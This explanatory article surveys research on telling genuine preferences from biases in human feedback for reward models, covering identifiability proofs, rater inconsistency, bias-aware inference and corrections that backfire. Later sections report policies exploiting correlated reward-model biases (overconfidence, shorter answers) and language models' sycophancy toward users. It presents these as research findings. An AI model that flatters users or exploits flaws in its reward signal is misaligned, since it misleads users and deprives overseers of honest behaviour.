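The Bradley-Terry formula shows how little the labels settle. Suppose that each longer answer has one extra paragraph, and that raters prefer it by 1 in log-odds, so it wins 73% of the time. If v is what the paragraph's content is worth to the raters and b is the pull of its length, the labels show only that

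v + b = 1

The content could be worth 1 with no bias, 0 with a bias of 1, or even −1 (a nuisance) with a bias of 2.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which captures what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

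"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, which is a rule for turning rewards into actions. The proof chooses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer may want long answers and always choose what they want, may want short answers and always choose the opposite, or may want nothing in particular and pick long answers out of habit.

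More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the same result, points out that data can't change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. If a developer initially thinks a love of detail is three times as likely as a bias towards length, the odds are still three to one after a million labels. This would be harmless in physics, because either theory would give the right predictions. But a developer has to decide how long the model's answers should be, and the two explanations lead to different decisions.

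### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any full explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of the three extreme explanations above adds only a few instructions to that shortest program, so it is among the simplest possible.

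Every sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can also be reversed by flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the person wants from its exact opposite.

These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones, mainly because it would have to specify the exact strength of each bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The mirror image is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

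### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what behaviour is reasonable. They call these assumptions normative and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters tend to choose what they value more, which rules out a rater who always chooses what they value less. But it treats everything that sways raters as value, so it can't separate value (v) from bias (b).

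A developer could also assume that repeating a paragraph doesn't improve an answer. Raters would compare each answer with a copy that repeats one paragraph of the usual length, and any preference for the copies would be bias. If the copies win 60% of the time, the bias b is 0.41 in log-odds, which leaves 0.59 for the value of the content.

We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want Bob's money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think, based on his confident play, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If we knew that her estimate came from the cards alone, we could rule out the second explanation. But we would have to know which parts of her thinking represented the cards, and that requires further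 assumptions.

### Evidence that ordinary labels don't provide

Items with known answers provide the most direct test. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters missed false statements they had been asked to find, which was clearly an error and not a matter of taste. But many tasks have no correct answer, and raters may be less biased on items that are easy enough to check.

Pairs that differ in one feature show whether people like that feature for its own sake. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, for instance, participants usually rejected added jargon, although raters had slightly favoured answers with jargon in ordinary data. Such pairs can also make a feature unusually obvious, so raters may spot a repeated paragraph when the answers are otherwise identical but miss it in ordinary answers. If length is worth 0.8 in ordinary comparisons, the 0.41 from the test is too low, and the content is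 worth only 0.2.

Random assignment shows whether a circumstance changed people's judgments. If the order of the answers changed them, that is enough to establish a bias, because hardly anyone thinks an answer is better for being on the left. But if two groups choose differently because they received different instructions, the experiment doesn't show which group expressed its real preference.

Asking a rater to judge the same items more than once can reveal noise. If the rater's answers to an item conflict, at least one of them is a poor guide to any settled preference. Repetition doesn't reveal bias, though, because a rater who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent.

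A person can also judge again after learning more or thinking longer. If a rater stops preferring an answer after learning that it contains a false date, the first choice was probably a mistake. A change of mind after an argument is harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky (1974), who asked people which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles and then argued for one of the answers. Some people changed their minds, but they might have reached a different conclusion after hearing a different argument. Researchers could present arguments for both sides in random order and see whether people still reach the same conclusion, though someone would still have to decide what counts as fair reflection.

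### Four types of response

Some labels may not express any preference, biased or otherwise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, sort raters' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion but answers because the task requires it.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
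- A measurement artefact results from misreading or misunderstanding the task.
- A genuine preference reflects what the person values, though it may still be unsettled.

To tell a bias from a preference, researchers have proposed repeating items, rewording them, swapping the order of answers, and comparing a rater's judgments on different items that involve the same value. They treat conflicting answers to repeated items as a sign of non-attitudes, and conflicting answers to reworded items as a sign of constructed preferences. These tests can't detect that raters interpret a word differently if each rater is consistent. For example, one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

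A first search for conflicting scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to chatbots and rated each answer, found 136 pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the pairs contained identical answers, so the other 71 conflicts could reflect real differences between the answers. In 44 pairs, the prompt, answer and model were all the same.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one non-attitude, a person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. In one constructed preference, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. The researchers suggest the answer seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

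These proportions don't show how common each type is overall, because the researchers classified only conflicting scores. They also had to rely on their own interpretation, and generally called a response a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about the content. Unsurprisingly, all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar pleasantries ended up in that group. The person who scored the greeting three times may also have been comparing it with different greetings from other models. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical, which is the identification problem again.

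To study the effect of rewording, researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. A person's two scores still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

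Average scores help separate noise from bias. In the reactor pair, 24% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, and one version averaged 14.9 points higher, so the wording shifted scores in a particular direction. In a pair about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people scored the versions that far apart, but the averages differed by only 1.1 points because the differences mostly cancelled out, as noise would.

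### Does filtering remove bias or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. An appendix describes a simulation with five randomly chosen raters per prompt. Drawing them only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

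According to the abstract, filtering also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points. But in the detailed results, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

This shows that filtering changes the results, but not that it makes them more accurate. The less consistent raters were more lenient, but PluriHarms has no correct harm scores to compare their ratings with, so we can't tell whether they were too lenient. If they weren't, filtering would add a bias towards strictness.

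The researchers measured inconsistency using each person's ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, rather than repeated items. They divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. Someone who gives five prompts about self-harm scores of 20, 45, 60, 80 and 95 may be distinguishing carefully between mild and serious requests, but will usually look less consistent than someone who gives all five a score between 90 and 95. The filter could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions.

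Filtering out inconsistent raters might also remove people who see two sides of a question. In Keswani and colleagues' study, people reversed their choices more often when a decision involved more trade-offs, so keeping only consistent raters could leave mostly people with firm views. Demographic and psychological traits predicted little of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so filtering would probably not exclude any one social group, but it could still exclude an opinion.

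Repeated items would make a fairer filter. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 labels cost $5,000, repeating 5% of them would add only $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Developers could then give unreliable labels less weight instead of dropping people. The researchers say it is still an open question whether either approach produces a better reward model.

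### When the bias is known

A person's mistakes can help a developer infer what the person wants, if the developer knows how the person tends to err. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who may or may not care about speed. A driver who plans well merges and stays in lane either way, so an observer learns nothing about the preference. A short-sighted driver who cares about speed starts to overtake because it brings progress right away, while a short-sighted driver who doesn't care about speed stays in lane. An observer who knows that the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell whether the driver cares about speed.

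Random mistakes can be informative too. Someone who always takes the better of two options shows only which one they prefer, while someone who takes it 73% of the time also shows how strongly they prefer it (by about 1 in log-odds). Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of noisy behaviour can convey far more about a reward than perfectly rational behaviour.

One study simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, in small random decision problems. An observer that knew exactly how each simulated person made decisions had to infer which of 64 reward functions the person had. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight kinds, at least at some strength, led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

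In experiments with simulated people, observers who treated a person's systematic bias as random noise sometimes did worse than if they had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Observers who knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than those who assumed noise. Because the people were simulated, these results show how much a correct model of a person would help, but not how to find one.

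### Learning a model of the person

A program could try to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, explain the appeal with the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects to need two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that treats the student as rational apart from random errors can't distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to finish late.

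Their method represents the person's planner with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assume that the person plans the same way on similar tasks, and they make one of two further assumptions.

In one version, the program is given the person's rewards for some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on the rest. In the other, the program is given no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

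The researchers tested both on simulated people moving around a grid of 196 squares. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by nearby rewards, and half of them also chose actions partly at random. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent obtained when it planned perfectly for the inferred reward.

| What the program assumed about the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
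|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Unknown biases, with rewards known for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Unknown biases, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Unknown biases, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without the optimal starting point, the program was better at predicting what people would do on grids with new walls. For people who were optimal, it predicted 72% of moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, so a developer who judged the two versions by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the wrong one.

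Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the neural network planned only approximately. When the researchers replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, agents obtained 88% to 99% of the maximum reward for people whose choices weren't random. This was better than with the learned planner, even though most of these people were biased. But for overconfident people who also acted partly at random, agents obtained only 9% with the exact planner, compared with 79% with a planner learned from tasks with known rewards.

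When people judge a language model's answers, questions with known answers could serve as the tasks with known rewards. A developer could measure how much length sways raters on answers that experts have checked, then subtract that effect from their ratings of other answers. This would work only if raters were equally biased on both sets, but Shah and colleagues point out that people probably have different biases on different kinds of task.

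### Changing the assumed rationality of each label

Horter and colleagues don't try to model how biases work. Instead, they ask an AI judge how likely it is that a bias influenced each label, and give suspicious labels less weight. They do this by varying the rationality parameter β (not the β that sets the price of moving away from the starting model). For each label,

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

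where D is the judge's estimate of the chance of bias, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A label with a 30% chance of bias therefore gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.05, so the method comes close to keeping some labels and discarding the rest.

Suppose raters choose a biased answer three times as often as the correct one. With β fixed at 1, the reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 lower than the biased one. If the judge gives the biased labels a β of 0.05 and the correct ones 0.95, the correct answer scores about 2.6 higher. If the judge swaps these values, the correct answer scores about 4.9 lower, so a bad judge can make the bias worse.

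The judge assesses both the situation and the answer the rater chose. The Linda problem can lead raters into a mistake, but a rater who avoids it provides a valuable label. In a small test by Horter and colleagues, the trained model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time when they used only a score for the situation, and 54.6% of the time when they used only a score for the chosen answer.

Their main experiment used questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. They simulated raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the labels.

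| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, fixed β | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model was correct 42.4% of the time, so the gains are large. In the first row, half the labels favoured each answer, so they gave no indication of which was correct, and the improvement must have come from the judge. For each bias, the researchers had also used 20 examples with known answers to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and had reversed its scores there.

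The method worked only for biases that the judge could recognise. The share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases on which the judge was at least 85% accurate, and by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate. Horter and colleagues note that inaccurate judging did no further damage, but with a fixed β the model was already correct less than 2% of the time, so it could hardly have done worse.

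All the questions had a correct answer. When a question has no correct answer, an AI judge that discounts a person's choice may be replacing the person's taste with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that their method targets errors that psychologists have studied for decades. That defence works for the Linda problem, but it would be much weaker for a preference for long or friendly answers.

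### Combining several kinds of feedback

Different kinds of feedback often have different biases, so a disagreement between them can expose one. For example, people comparing two answers might prefer the one with an extra paragraph by 1 in log-odds, but when they edit the answer for their own use, they might favor keeping that paragraph by only 0.2. If length doesn't affect editing, the paragraph's content accounts for 0.2 of the preference and the other 0.8 is bias. But editing may be biased too, because leaving a paragraph in takes less effort than deleting it.

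A learner can combine several kinds of feedback by choosing the reward that makes all of it most probable, with a separate rationality parameter β for each kind. Horter and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and colleagues (2022) on how rationality varies between comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. A separate β gives less weight to the noisier kinds, but it doesn't remove a bias. If people choose overlong answers and also write overlong examples, combining the two makes the learner more confident that longer answers are better.

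### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Removing a correctly identified bias can make a model worse if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose a careful answer with a caveat is worth 1.0 and a blunt answer is worth 0.8. The reward model adds 0.5 to the careful answer for its length and 0.5 to the blunt one for its confidence. The two biases cancel, so the careful answer correctly leads by 0.2. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty coefficient is 0.1, the trained policy gives the careful answer 88% of the time. If the developer removes only the length bonus, the blunt answer leads by 0.3, and the trained policy gives the careful answer 5% of the time.

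Removing one unwanted feature from the reward doesn't stop training from exploiting others that are correlated with it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They classify the result of a correction by whether the policy's true quality rises or falls and whether any other unwanted feature changes.

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
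|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can distinguish the four outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and produce all four outcomes by changing only the starting model.

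The example above shows why. Removing the bonus for length does no harm if the starting model never gives blunt answers, but it ruins the policy if the model gives them half the time. The corrected reward model gets the same score in both cases because the test set is identical.

To see whether this happens in real training, the researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama model with a public reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They repeated each setting four times.

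| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of more confidence in a correct answer than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction had worked. The researchers explain the rise in confidence by noting that expressions of doubt add length and that reward models tend to give them lower scores. But confidence rose only slightly while trivia accuracy fell sharply, so the penalty may also have reduced accuracy in other ways.

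Length can also be linked to sycophancy. Among 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A penalty on length might therefore encourage sycophancy, but it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment.

They also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all the answers to one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to give higher rewards to shorter answers. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the original length bias, whether that had been towards longer or shorter answers. Using the corrected rewards to choose among several answers improved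 results in some cases and worsened them in others. With one reward model, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues recommend judging a correction by the answers it leads a policy to give. A developer can train one policy with the corrected reward and one with the original, or use each reward to pick the best of several answers. The developer then compares the answers' true quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. The researchers prove that this comparison can distinguish the four outcomes, provided it covers every unwanted feature. They advise repeating it with at least two different starting models and reporting how the correction changed the overall size of the rewards.

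None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had all this evidence. Five had reduced true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own retests. Another 12 had improved the trained policy but had not been fully checked for changes in other features. The remaining 13 had no measurements of a trained policy's quality.

The recommended test can miss a feature that nobody thought to track. Because it compares averages, it could also miss a policy that became overconfident on some questions and too hesitant on others. It also needs a measure of true quality, and if that measure has to come from people's judgments, the developer would again have to decide which of those people's preferences were biases.
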